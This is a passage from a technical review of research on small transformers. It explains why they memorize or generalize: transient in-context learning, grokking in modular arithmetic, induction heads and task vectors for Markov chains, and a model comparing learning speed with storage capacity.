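where E<sub>copy</sub> and E<sub>recall</sub> measure how far each strategy is from its ideal form. The last term penalizes having both a and d, as the two strategies compete for the first layer. The vector d is longer than a, so it takes longer to learn. If μ is positive, perfect copying still leaves some loss, and the model learns to copy first and then loses the ability. If μ is zero, copying appears first and lasts.

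The researchers built the fading into the model, so reproducing it is weak evidence for the model. But the model also led them to a new experiment. Normally, the context contains a different drawing of the queried character, so copying requires an imperfect match. When they put the identical drawing in the context instead, copying persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, though copying had not finished fading in the ordinary run of that network.

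### Abilities that rise and collapse in a text model

*What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) looked for similar changes in a language model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on text resembling TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Most of the model's word associations emerged at consistent times across five runs and appeared stable, but three of eight abilities related to sentence structure peaked early and then collapsed in every run.

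| Ability | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence endings | 74% | 24% |
| Continuations after modal verbs | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

The peaks came between steps 180 and 2,130. To find where the model lost the ability to end sentences, the researchers compared the peak and final checkpoints of two further runs. Patching the activity of the first three layers from one checkpoint into the other raised accuracy by 38 percentage points in one run and 23 in the other, though the second result was statistically weaker. The researchers also traced the collapse in each run to a single attention head, which differed between the runs. Some of these heads had opposite effects on different abilities, which suggests they had taken on new roles rather than just deteriorated.

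Li and Sreedhar present this as a source of hypotheses at one small scale. Ordinary text has no fixed list of tasks, so they could not compare the model with M and G. The early successes might have come from a general rule of grammar or from a rough pattern that happened to work on the tests.

### Why the curves do not settle the cause

An ability can disappear after holding steady, or return after fading. The copying ability that Chan and colleagues observed for 500,000 steps disappeared when others trained for longer. When Singh and colleagues added feedforward layers to their two-layer network and used only five drawings per class, copying faded and later came back, so they avoided conclusions about the final behaviour of these networks.

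In other runs, copying never developed, so it could not fade. This happened with one-layer networks, with fewer classes and drawings, and with two standard ways of encoding positions in the two-layer network.

Carroll and colleagues could not determine why their networks trained on many tasks stayed near ridge. The networks may have lacked the capacity for an accurate version of dMMSE, or needed more training. Another possibility is that they became less able to change, since many weights in similar networks collapse towards zero late in training.

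Several explanations of fading predict nearly the same rise and fall. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) propose that networks learn to copy faster than they memorize, and that regularization can later weaken the copying circuit. Carroll and colleagues propose that networks start with a simple solution and move to a more complex one with lower loss.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* that recall improves as a network sees more examples of each rare class, until recall outperforms copying. They do not resolve the 2023 case, in which both strategies could in theory do equally well. The experiment with identical drawings suggests that copying did slightly worse in practice in that case because it had to match different drawings.

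Longer training also brings more data and, in many experiments, a falling learning rate, so a curve of accuracy against training steps cannot separate the effects of training length, data and learning rate.

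## Experiments that reuse a fixed set of training examples

A network trained repeatedly on the same examples can memorize those examples as well as the underlying tasks. The number of distinct examples then matters in the same way as dataset size in ordinary machine learning. In modular arithmetic, the best-studied case, networks often memorize the examples first and learn the rule much later, which is the reverse of transient generalization.

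### Filling in a table

Modular addition takes the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 5, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The table has an entry for each of the 25 sums, with question marks for the five that the experimenter holds out.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
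| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

The network trains repeatedly on the 20 visible sums, or 80% of the table. It can get all 20 right by storing the answers, but it has to guess the other five unless it learns the rule. Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2.

### Grokking

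Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on tables like this for many operations. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures this delay as the number of steps needed to learn the held-out pairs divided by the number needed to learn the training examples, which here is about 1,000.

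The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. Power and colleagues trained networks on a table for combining reorderings of five objects and found that, at around 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make generalizing take five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

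When the networks trained on a larger share of the table, accuracy on training and held-out pairs rose closer together in time. Grokking was typical only when the dataset was barely large enough for the network to generalize within the allotted training time. For some operations, no share was large enough. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized the training pairs, even with 95% of the table.

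In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule a one-layer transformer learned from 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. The network represents each number as a rotation and adds numbers by combining their rotations. With modulus 5, for example, 3 would be three-fifths of a turn and 4 would be four-fifths, so together they would make one and two-fifths turns, which ends at the same position as 2. The network does this at five rotation speeds at once, and only the correct answer scores highly at all of them.

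Because the researchers knew the rule, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each point in training. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training set. From then until about epoch 9,400, the rotation circuit grew steadily while the loss on held-out pairs stayed high. That loss then fell suddenly as weight decay removed the memorized answers, so the jump in accuracy came at the end of a long, gradual change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still gives this account.

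### A critical dataset size

Why would a network abandon a solution that already gets every training example right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that memorizing requires larger weights. With weight decay, training in effect minimizes

prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. A network can lower its prediction loss by giving the correct answers higher scores, but higher scores usually require larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the general rule is more efficient than the stored answers but takes longer to learn, the network memorizes first and then shifts to the rule.

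Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, whereas the rotation rule takes weights of the same size for any number of examples. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which memorization and the rule need equally large weights to reach the same scores. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that used the rotation rule did not.

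The theory also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from near perfect to near zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples in the second stage, so new information could not have overwritten the rule. The drop occurred at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this because changing that strength scales the penalty on both circuits equally.

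This seems to conflict with Power and colleagues, who found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. But they stopped training after 100,000 steps, so they counted a network that would have generalized later as a failure. Weight decay can make a network switch from memorizing to using the rule sooner without changing which solution it eventually reaches.

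Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up with a mixture of stored answers and the rule. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, and at least six settled at middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, because it happened rarely and the theory allowed it but did not require it.

### Why the order is reversed

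Whether a network memorizes or generalizes first depends on both the speed of learning and the final loss. When the table of examples is small, the network trains on each one thousands of times and can memorize it quickly. The general rule achieves the same perfect training accuracy with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it.

In the regression and Markov chain experiments, by contrast, a model predicts its training data better by storing the tasks than by using the general rule, so further training can favour memorization.

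| | Fixed table | New sequences from K tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What the network can memorize | Individual examples | Whole tasks |
| Learned first | Stored answers | General rule, at intermediate K |
| Better training predictions | About equal | Stored tasks |
| Favoured later | General rule, above the critical size | Stored tasks |

Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency also explains why regularization preserved copying in Singh and colleagues' experiments with labelled images. But efficiency alone would not predict that copying would fade again under much stronger regularization, as it did.

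### What later work confirmed and revised

The dependence on dataset size also appears on other problems. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that networks trained on an arithmetic task generalized at about the time they fit the training set if it contained enough numbers. The threshold was between 4,000 and 8,000 numbers when they were written in base 8, and about 500 in base 6. Below the threshold, generalization took tens of thousands of steps or stayed incomplete.

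The link to the size of the weights is less simple. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) supports it with measurements of the norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, at the moment of grokking. For modulus 59, the norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of examples used for training varied from 30% to 65%, but it changed with the modulus and the strength of weight decay.

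*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay between memorization and generalization to how much larger the weights are during memorization than after generalization. Multiplication modulo 97 took about 3.5 times as long to grok as addition, and its networks had much larger weights during memorization. The operation itself may not be the reason, since Power and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo 97 without zero has the same table as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

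Grokking does not require weight decay. Power and colleagues observed it in their million-step run with weight decay turned off. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay while its weights grew. Varma and colleagues acknowledge such cases and suspect that ordinary training has another, weaker bias towards efficient circuits. Such a bias would preserve their explanation, but they did not test for it.

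Without weight decay, generalization may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grok and later stop generalizing, which the paper calls anti-grokking. In a matching run with a small amount of weight decay, accuracy on new examples stayed high.

The order of the examples can also affect whether a network generalizes. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network that saw its examples in random order memorized them and did not generalize within 5,000 epochs, while one that saw them in a structured order began to generalize in the first epoch. The paper does not present order as a universal explanation for grokking, because grokking also occurs when every update uses the whole training set and order cannot matter.

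More data does not always speed up learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in score tables for aligning two short DNA strings. The networks generalized in the fewest updates with an intermediate number of examples and needed more updates with a larger training set. On three-digit multiplication, extra examples helped at first but then made little difference.

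To look for a cause, So and colleagues studied cellular automata, in which a simple rule updates a row of zeros and ones. Under one such rule, no single input predicts the output on average, but small samples contain more chance correlations than larger ones, and these can help a network start learning. When the researchers added such correlations to the training data, networks generalized sooner on unbiased test data.

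They also attached four random bits to each DNA answer. No rule could predict these bits, so the networks had to memorize them. With larger datasets, the networks learned the score tables before they had memorized the bits, which shows that a network can learn a rule before it finishes memorizing.

### Varying tasks and examples together

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two designs. Its networks had to compute ax + by modulo 29 from up to 32 examples in the context. There are 29² = 841 possible tasks (a, b) and 841 possible input pairs (x, y). The researchers varied both the number of training tasks and the share of input pairs that appeared in training.

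This gives four kinds of test, depending on whether the task and the input pairs are new. The six-layer networks fell into four groups:

| Network behaviour | Seen task, seen pairs | Seen task, new pairs | New task, seen pairs | New task, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes tasks and pairs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Generalizes to new pairs only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Generalizes to new tasks only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
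| Generalizes to both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Networks handled new input pairs better when they were trained on a larger share of the pairs, as in the original grokking experiments. They began to solve new tasks once they were trained on about 256 tasks. This threshold is not directly comparable with those in regression, because 256 tasks cover 30% of the family, whereas the regression family is infinite. He and colleagues also chose the tasks in structured groups of four and gave every task equal space in each batch. They report that the networks could not learn any tasks with ordinary random batches.

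With 256 training tasks, a two-layer network did not learn to solve new tasks, but a four-layer network did. A six-layer network also learned to, but later lost most of the ability despite strong weight decay. He et al. attribute the loss to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits. They also found that networks became less accurate on their training tasks as they got better at new ones. If storing tasks improves predictions on the training data, weight decay has to outweigh that advantage, which it does not have to do when a network learns a simple addition table.

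The networks that solved new tasks used two methods. Suppose the hidden task is 2x + 3y modulo 29, and the context shows that (2, 3) gives 13. For the query (4, 6), a network can double the earlier answer to get 26. This method, which He and colleagues call ratio matching, works only if the query is a multiple of an earlier example. If the context also shows that (1, 5) gives 17, a network can answer the query (3, 8) by adding the two examples, which gives 30, or 1 modulo 29. This method, modular regression, works for many more queries. With about ten examples, the four-layer network used modular regression, but the two-layer network still relied on ratio matching.

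### How much a network can store

A network that has more examples than it can store might have to generalize. To find out how much a network can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so each symbol carried 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704. The researchers measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the training sequences with the trained network than without it.

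Networks memorized small datasets completely. As the dataset grew, the total stored information levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). One network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. With twice as many sequences, it could store only about half the information in each, on average. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter during training raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These capacities are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

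Morris and colleagues then trained on web text, where networks can both memorize and generalize. To separate the two, they counted information as memorized only if a reference model trained on much more text lacked it. A network's loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it, which is a form of double descent. The researchers suggest that a network that can no longer store every example separately has to save space by using patterns the examples share.

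Morris and colleagues use "grokking" for the start of this improvement, which they found by comparing networks trained on datasets of different sizes. Power and colleagues used the word for a different phenomenon, delayed generalization during the training of one network on one dataset.

Lack of storage capacity also cannot explain grokking in modular arithmetic. A training set of half the table for division modulo 97 contains 4,656 answers of about 6.6 bits each, or roughly 31,000 bits. The network that Power and colleagues used had about 400,000 parameters, not counting its input and output embeddings. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could store more than 1.4 million bits, about 47 times the size of the training answers.

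Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimated a rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, rather than 3.6, for small transformers that had to learn one random answer per example. Even at that lower rate, the network of Power and colleagues would have had about ten times the capacity it needed.

### Small networks that extrapolate

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, claim that small networks have to learn rules, while larger ones memorize. They trained four transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out only 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They separately trained networks of the same designs on 50 sentences naming capital cities. The parameter counts below are for the arithmetic networks; the capital-city networks were slightly larger.

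| Parameters | Held-out sums correct | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The pattern is clear, and it reappeared when Barron and White retrained every network with the same regularization. But the 40 tests consist of only four questions, each asked ten times. Barron and White also report the best score from evaluations run every 250 steps, and those evaluations included the held-out sums. The smallest network reached a perfect score several times during training but did not hold it throughout. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and fewer than 5% of subtractions. Barron and White describe its success as narrow extrapolation.

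The 50 capitals are weak evidence about storage. The smallest network failed to learn them, and one about three times as large succeeded. The researchers did not vary the number of facts, so they could not measure either network's capacity. If the capitals average eight letters, spelling them all takes at most about 1,900 bits. The smallest network could hold more than three times that amount at 3.6 bits per parameter, but not quite all of it at Song and Ye's lower rate. Neither rate comes from networks this small, so the smallest network may have lacked the capacity or may just have trained poorly.

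The results also do not show a trade-off within one network, because the arithmetic and capitals results came from separate training runs. When Barron and White trained networks on both tasks together, the smallest did badly at both, and none of the networks solved the held-out sums.

Song and Ye offer another reason why smaller networks might generalize more readily. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. Small ones generalized without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training answers, while larger ones memorized first and generalized later. Song and Ye also measured how long each network took to memorize random answers, to compare the speeds of memorization and generalization.

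Grokking began near the network size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule. That predicted size was about 48% too large, but it was more accurate than predictions based on storage capacity alone. A small network may therefore learn a rule because it memorizes slowly rather than because it lacks the capacity to memorize.

Larger networks in these experiments still learned the rule eventually, but Barron and White's largest network did not, even after 1.5 million steps. This may be because their dataset contained only 196 sums. Varma and colleagues note that when a table is small enough, even the full table may fall below the critical size, so memorizing would remain the more efficient solution.

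## The circuits that memorize and generalize

Researchers look for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to produce a behaviour, to find out how a network carries out its strategy. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in two-layer transformers trained on K Markov chains. The generalizing circuit looks up what followed earlier visits to the current state. The memorizing circuit condenses the whole walk into one vector that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities.

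### Cutting, swapping and decoding

Each attention or feedforward block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. A later block therefore receives the sum of contributions from earlier blocks, and an experimenter can change one contribution without changing the others. Gibson and colleagues count 23 of these connections between blocks in their network.

Ablation means cutting a connection to see whether the network depends on it. The researchers ran a network on 512 sequences, replaced the vector on one connection with its average over those sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The average carries no information about any particular sequence, but it disrupts the network less than a vector of zeros would. After testing every connection, they kept the important ones and cut the others all at once. If the remaining connections form a complete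 circuit, the predictions should stay close to the originals.

Patching replaces an internal vector with the one the network produced at the same place for a different sequence. If the predictions change to fit the other sequence, the network was using information in that vector.

Decoding means training a simple formula to extract information from a vector, such as which chain produced the sequence. It can show that the vector contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

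*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that ablating a circuit after training shows that the finished model depends on it, but not that the ability developed because the circuit formed. Gibson and colleagues also tracked attention throughout training and found that its patterns changed together with the predictions.

### The generalizing circuit

For Markov chains, the generalizing predictor G counts which states followed earlier visits to the current one. If a three-state chain has produced the walk ABACABA, the current state is A, and G counts B twice and C once. A circuit called a statistical induction head can do this counting with two attention layers.

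1. The first layer looks back one position from each state and adds a copy of the previous state to the vector there. The copy goes into separate coordinates, so it does not get mixed up with the state itself.
2. The second layer compares the current state, A, with these copies and attends to the positions where they match.
3. The second layer averages the states at the matching positions.

| Position | State | Copy of the previous state | Match with the current A? |
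|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | A | B | no |
| 4 | C | A | yes |
| 5 | A | C | no |
| 6 | B | A | yes |
| 7 | A | B | no |

The matching positions contain B, C and B, so the average is 2/3 B and 1/3 C. A later feedforward block can turn this average into a prediction. G would add one imaginary move to each state's count, which gives probabilities of 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A.

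Gibson and colleagues traced this circuit in a network trained on 1,024 chains. It differed from the textbook version only in passing the information for matching through the first feedforward block, which an induction head does not need. They suggest that this block may clean up the pairs of states before the second layer uses them.

The first layer must make the copies before the second layer can match them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer transformer with a single attention head would have to be exponentially wider to do the same job. In experiments by Gibson and colleagues, a one-layer network never developed either strategy that uses bigrams.

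Researchers first found simple copying induction heads in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning. The evidence was strong for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) then reproduced the effects of burstiness and the number of classes in a minimal attention-only network that labelled items. Reddy also studied the sudden formation of the network's induction head.

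The statistical version, which averages over all the matches, comes from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024). Each training sequence came from a new Markov chain, so the networks had no list of chains to memorize. The networks first predicted from unigrams, then switched abruptly to bigrams. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The networks learned bigrams faster on chains whose unigrams gave no useful information, so learning the simpler unigram strategy may delay learning the better bigram one.

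*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) analyses less strict matching, where the head also gives some weight to partial matches. This smooths its estimates.

### Why the induction head forms suddenly

Copying the previous state helps little unless the second layer looks for the copies, and looking for them helps little until they exist. A network with neither ability therefore has almost no incentive to develop them, and its loss stays flat for a while. Gibson and colleagues show that two weak statistical biases get it started:

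- With ten states, a chain returns to its starting state after two moves about 10.8% of the time on average, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. This favours attention to the previous state.
- States that often follow the current state have slightly more copies of it among the states before them. This favours matching.

Both abilities grow slowly until they are strong enough to reinforce each other, and then the loss drops sharply. When the researchers removed the first bias from the data of a simplified network, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, as they had predicted. But their formula for how the delay depends on sequence length does not hold with rotary position encoding, which their main network uses.

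*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also traces the sudden drop in loss to a few quantities. It uses 19 parameters to describe a network, and three of them together form the induction head. Training only those three produced nearly the same drop, but slightly earlier.

### The memorizing circuit

Gibson and colleagues call the memorizing circuit a task recognition head. In the earlier example, one stored chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and the other switches with probability 0.9. The circuit has to identify which of the two produced a walk.

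1. **Encode.** The first attention layer again copies the previous state to each position. The first feedforward block then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. For simplicity, let this vector be a single number, +1 if the two states are the same and −1 if they differ.
2. **Pool.** The second attention layer gives roughly equal weight to all positions and averages these numbers. AAAABBBB has six pairs of equal states and one unequal pair, so its average is 5/7, or 0.71. ABBABAAB has two equal pairs and five unequal ones, so its average is −0.43.
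3. **Decode.** The second feedforward block combines the average with the current state, which is B in both walks. A positive average points to the chain that stays, so the block gives another B a probability of about 0.9. A negative average points to the chain that switches, so the probability is about 0.1.

In a real network, the average is a vector with many coordinates, which researchers call a task vector. An average over pairs can identify a chain because, apart from the starting state, a walk's log-probability under a chain is a sum with one term per pair.

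The circuit needs the feedforward block in the first step. Without it, the vector for a pair would be one vector for the first state plus another for the second, and the average over a walk would depend only on how often each state appeared in each position. In both walks, A comes first in four pairs and second in three, while B comes first in three and second in four. The averages would be identical, so the circuit could not distinguish the two chains.

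The memorizing and generalizing circuits both begin by copying the previous state, and differ mainly in the second layer. An induction head attends only to matching positions, whereas a task recognition head spreads its attention over the whole walk. In Singh and colleagues' labelled-character networks, the first layer changed instead, so a shift from generalizing to memorizing does not always affect the same part of a network.

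The traced memorizing circuit comes from a network trained on 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, the same few connections did not reproduce the network's predictions well, and adding more connections improved the match only gradually. The memorizing circuit is therefore less clear in networks trained on 128 chains, where memorization later replaces generalization.

### Three tests of the task vector

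Gibson and colleagues first checked whether task vectors distinguish the chains. They collected the vectors from many sequences and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Early in training, vectors from different chains overlapped in diffuse clouds. Later, each chain had its own cluster. However, t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and it does not show whether the network uses the vectors.

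The researchers tested this directly by patching. They saved the network's task vectors as it read a sequence from one chain, then inserted them while it read a sequence from another. The network then used the first chain's transition probabilities, but applied them to the current state of the second sequence.

In the two-chain example, the network would normally predict another A with probability 0.9 after the walk BBBBAAAA. With the task vector from ABBABAAB patched in, it would predict B with probability 0.9, because it would treat the walk as coming from the chain that switches. The task vector determines which chain's probabilities the network retrieves, while the current state reaches the decoder by another route. Patching also worked with 64 and 128 chains, so those networks use task vectors even though the rest of their circuit is more complicated.

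The remaining test measures how much information the vector contains about the chain. It takes log<sub>2</sub> K bits to identify one of K equally likely chains, or 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimated information rose towards this limit during training. The researchers calculated it from the vectors for individual pairs, assuming the averages follow a bell-shaped distribution. For 64 chains, the estimate fell late in training, which they think was an artefact of the method.

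### When the memorizing circuit generalizes

A task recognition head can also generalize. Suppose each pair vector has one coordinate for every possible pair (100 coordinates for ten states), with a 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 everywhere else. The average of these vectors then gives the frequency of each pair. In AAAABBBB, for example, BB makes up three of the seven pairs and BA does not occur, so B has always followed B. A decoder can use these frequencies to predict the next state for any chain, including one that was not in the training data.

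To test whether a network would learn this, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified version of the circuit. One feedforward network encoded neighbouring pairs, a plain average pooled the results, and a second network made the prediction. This design cannot form an induction head, but with many training chains and a task vector of roughly 100 numbers or more, it still predicted new chains almost as well as G. With few training chains, it memorized them, even when the vector was large enough to hold all the transition probabilities.

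The full transformer behaved similarly when its second attention layer was forced to weight all positions equally. It could still learn bigram inference, but only once its vectors had about 100 numbers. The standard network's vectors have 64 numbers, too few to record all the pair frequencies separately.

The same kind of circuit can therefore memorize or generalize, depending on what its task vector contains. To examine the task vectors of the networks that memorized, the researchers trained one decoder to identify the chain from a vector and another to recover the transition frequencies. For comparison, they made two sets of reference vectors, one optimized for identifying the chain and the other for recovering the frequencies.

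When the number of chains was small enough relative to the size of the vector, the transformer's vectors identified chains better than the reference vectors designed to record transition frequencies did. But the transformer's vectors never recorded transition frequencies better than the reference vectors designed to identify chains. This suggests that the memorizing networks represented how likely each stored chain was rather than keeping a general record of the walk.

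### What is known about regression

Networks trained on regression also use task vectors. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained transformers on three tasks at a time. The three tasks were all biased dice, all Markov chains or all regression problems with six coefficients. They computed each task vector by averaging a network's internal vectors over many sequences from one task and subtracting the average over all three tasks.

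Partway through a sequence, the internal vector was close to a weighted average of the three task vectors, with weights that closely followed the posterior probabilities the memorizing predictor M would calculate. Replacing these weights with random ones moved the predictions towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. In regression, the typical difference from that mixture fell from 2.8 to 1.1, so changing the weights only partly controlled the predictions.

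In another experiment, three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences and many rare tasks supplied the rest. With enough rare tasks, the networks could also solve new tasks. Yan and colleagues then removed from the internal vectors either the directions along which the common tasks' vectors differ or a small set of directions at right angles to these, chosen for their importance to rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each removal destroyed. Values above 100% mean the predictions became worse than they would be without context.

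| Problem | Directions removed | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Other set | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Other set | 2% | nearly 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Other set | 3% | 85% |

Random sets of the same size had little effect. So one regression network can keep the information for memorized tasks largely separate from what it uses on new ones. But this shows only where the information is, not how the network calculates a new task's coefficients from the examples. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of generalization.

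*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) designs a circuit that could calculate dMMSE, the memorizing predictor. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves by construction that a transformer can approximate ridge regression as closely as desired.

Many proposed circuits use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess at the coefficients to reduce the error on the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on analyses in which each layer of simplified attention performs one such adjustment.

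A trained network may use a different method from any of these designs. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) compares trained transformers with a circuit that calculates the least squares answer directly. The circuit uses layer normalization, which rescales vectors, to perform division. Some networks trained with a penalty on their weights mainly used this method, but another, unidentified mechanism further improved their answers. In one run, the network may not have used layer normalization for the division.

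## Tests of learning speed against storage capacity

A network may generalize because it has too little room to store its training tasks, or because it learns the general rule before it finishes storing them. Slowing down the learning of the general rule without changing the network's size is a better test than varying its width, which cannot separate these explanations. The task diversity threshold, the number of training tasks the network needs before it generalizes, should stay the same if it depends on storage capacity and rise if it depends on learning speed.

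In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) expressed the speed explanation as equations and checked them on a small transformer. Gibson and colleagues then changed the learning speed of particular circuits and found one threshold that depends on speed, and evidence for a second, higher threshold that depends on capacity.

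### A model with separate parts for storing and copying

Nguyen and Reddy generated K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence contained 100 labelled items, followed by one of those items repeated without its label. They tested copying and recall separately, as Chan and colleagues did with handwritten characters.

The transformer had one attention layer followed by a three-layer feedforward network. With far fewer than 10,000 items, it learned to recall but not to copy. The reverse happened with far more items, and the change between the two was abrupt.

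To explain this, they reduced the transformer to two parts:

- The feedforward part receives only the query q. It outputs a score f, which is positive if it favours the label +1 and negative if it favours −1.
- The attention part compares the query with every item x<sub>j</sub> in the context and takes a weighted vote of their labels ℓ<sub>j</sub>.

The vote is

s = w Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> ℓ<sub>j</sub>, with a<sub>j</sub> proportional to exp(β x<sub>j</sub>·q)

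where the weights a<sub>j</sub> add up to one. Two numbers describe the whole attention part. The match strength β determines how strongly it favours items that resemble the query, and the label weight w determines how much the vote counts. The model adds the two scores and gives the label +1 a probability of σ(f + s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

When the items have many coordinates, x<sub>j</sub>·q is close to 1 for the matching item and close to 0 for the others. With n items in the context, the matching item therefore gets a weight of e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + n − 1). For n = 100, this weight is 1% at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 8. The model copies well once both β and w are large.

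In the model, storing and copying take place in separate parts that affect each other only through the loss. Despite this simplification, the model reproduced the threshold, the sudden start of copying and its later disappearance.

### Why stored labels slow down copying

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to the correct label's score is −(1 − p), so each example changes β and w in proportion to 1 − p. Early in training, the attention part contributes almost nothing, so p depends on the feedforward part alone. If the feedforward part has not stored an item, p is about 0.5, and so is 1 − p. If it already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01, and the example contributes only a fiftieth as much to learning to copy.

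Let c<sub>1</sub> be the average of 1 − p over all K items, using the feedforward part alone. It starts near 0.5 and falls towards zero as that part stores the labels. When β and w are still small, gradient descent changes them at the rates

dw/dt = (c<sub>1</sub>/n) (e<sup>β</sup> − c<sub>2</sub>w)

dβ/dt = (c<sub>1</sub>/n) w e<sup>β</sup>

where c<sub>2</sub> is another quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the stored labels. Both rates are small at first because only one of the n context items matches the query. As w and β grow, they speed up each other's growth, so copying appears suddenly after a long wait.

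Storage slows the development of copying by reducing c<sub>1</sub>, but copying hardly affects storage until copying appears. If the feedforward part stores every label first, c<sub>1</sub> reaches zero and copying never develops.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a similar result for a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers. Let r be the share of queries about rare items, which the network cannot store, and v the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the usual one. Once the network has stored the usual answers, the gradient that builds the copying circuit shrinks to r + (1 − r)v times its former size. With r = 0.2 and v = 0.1, this factor is 0.28. The proof applies to large vocabularies and nearly perfect storage.

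In that setting, stored answers delay copying but do not prevent it, because some queries always require the context. The paper also proves that, in long contexts, repeating the relevant pair b times multiplies the gradient by b. This offers an explanation for the effect of burstiness in earlier experiments.

### The condition for generalizing

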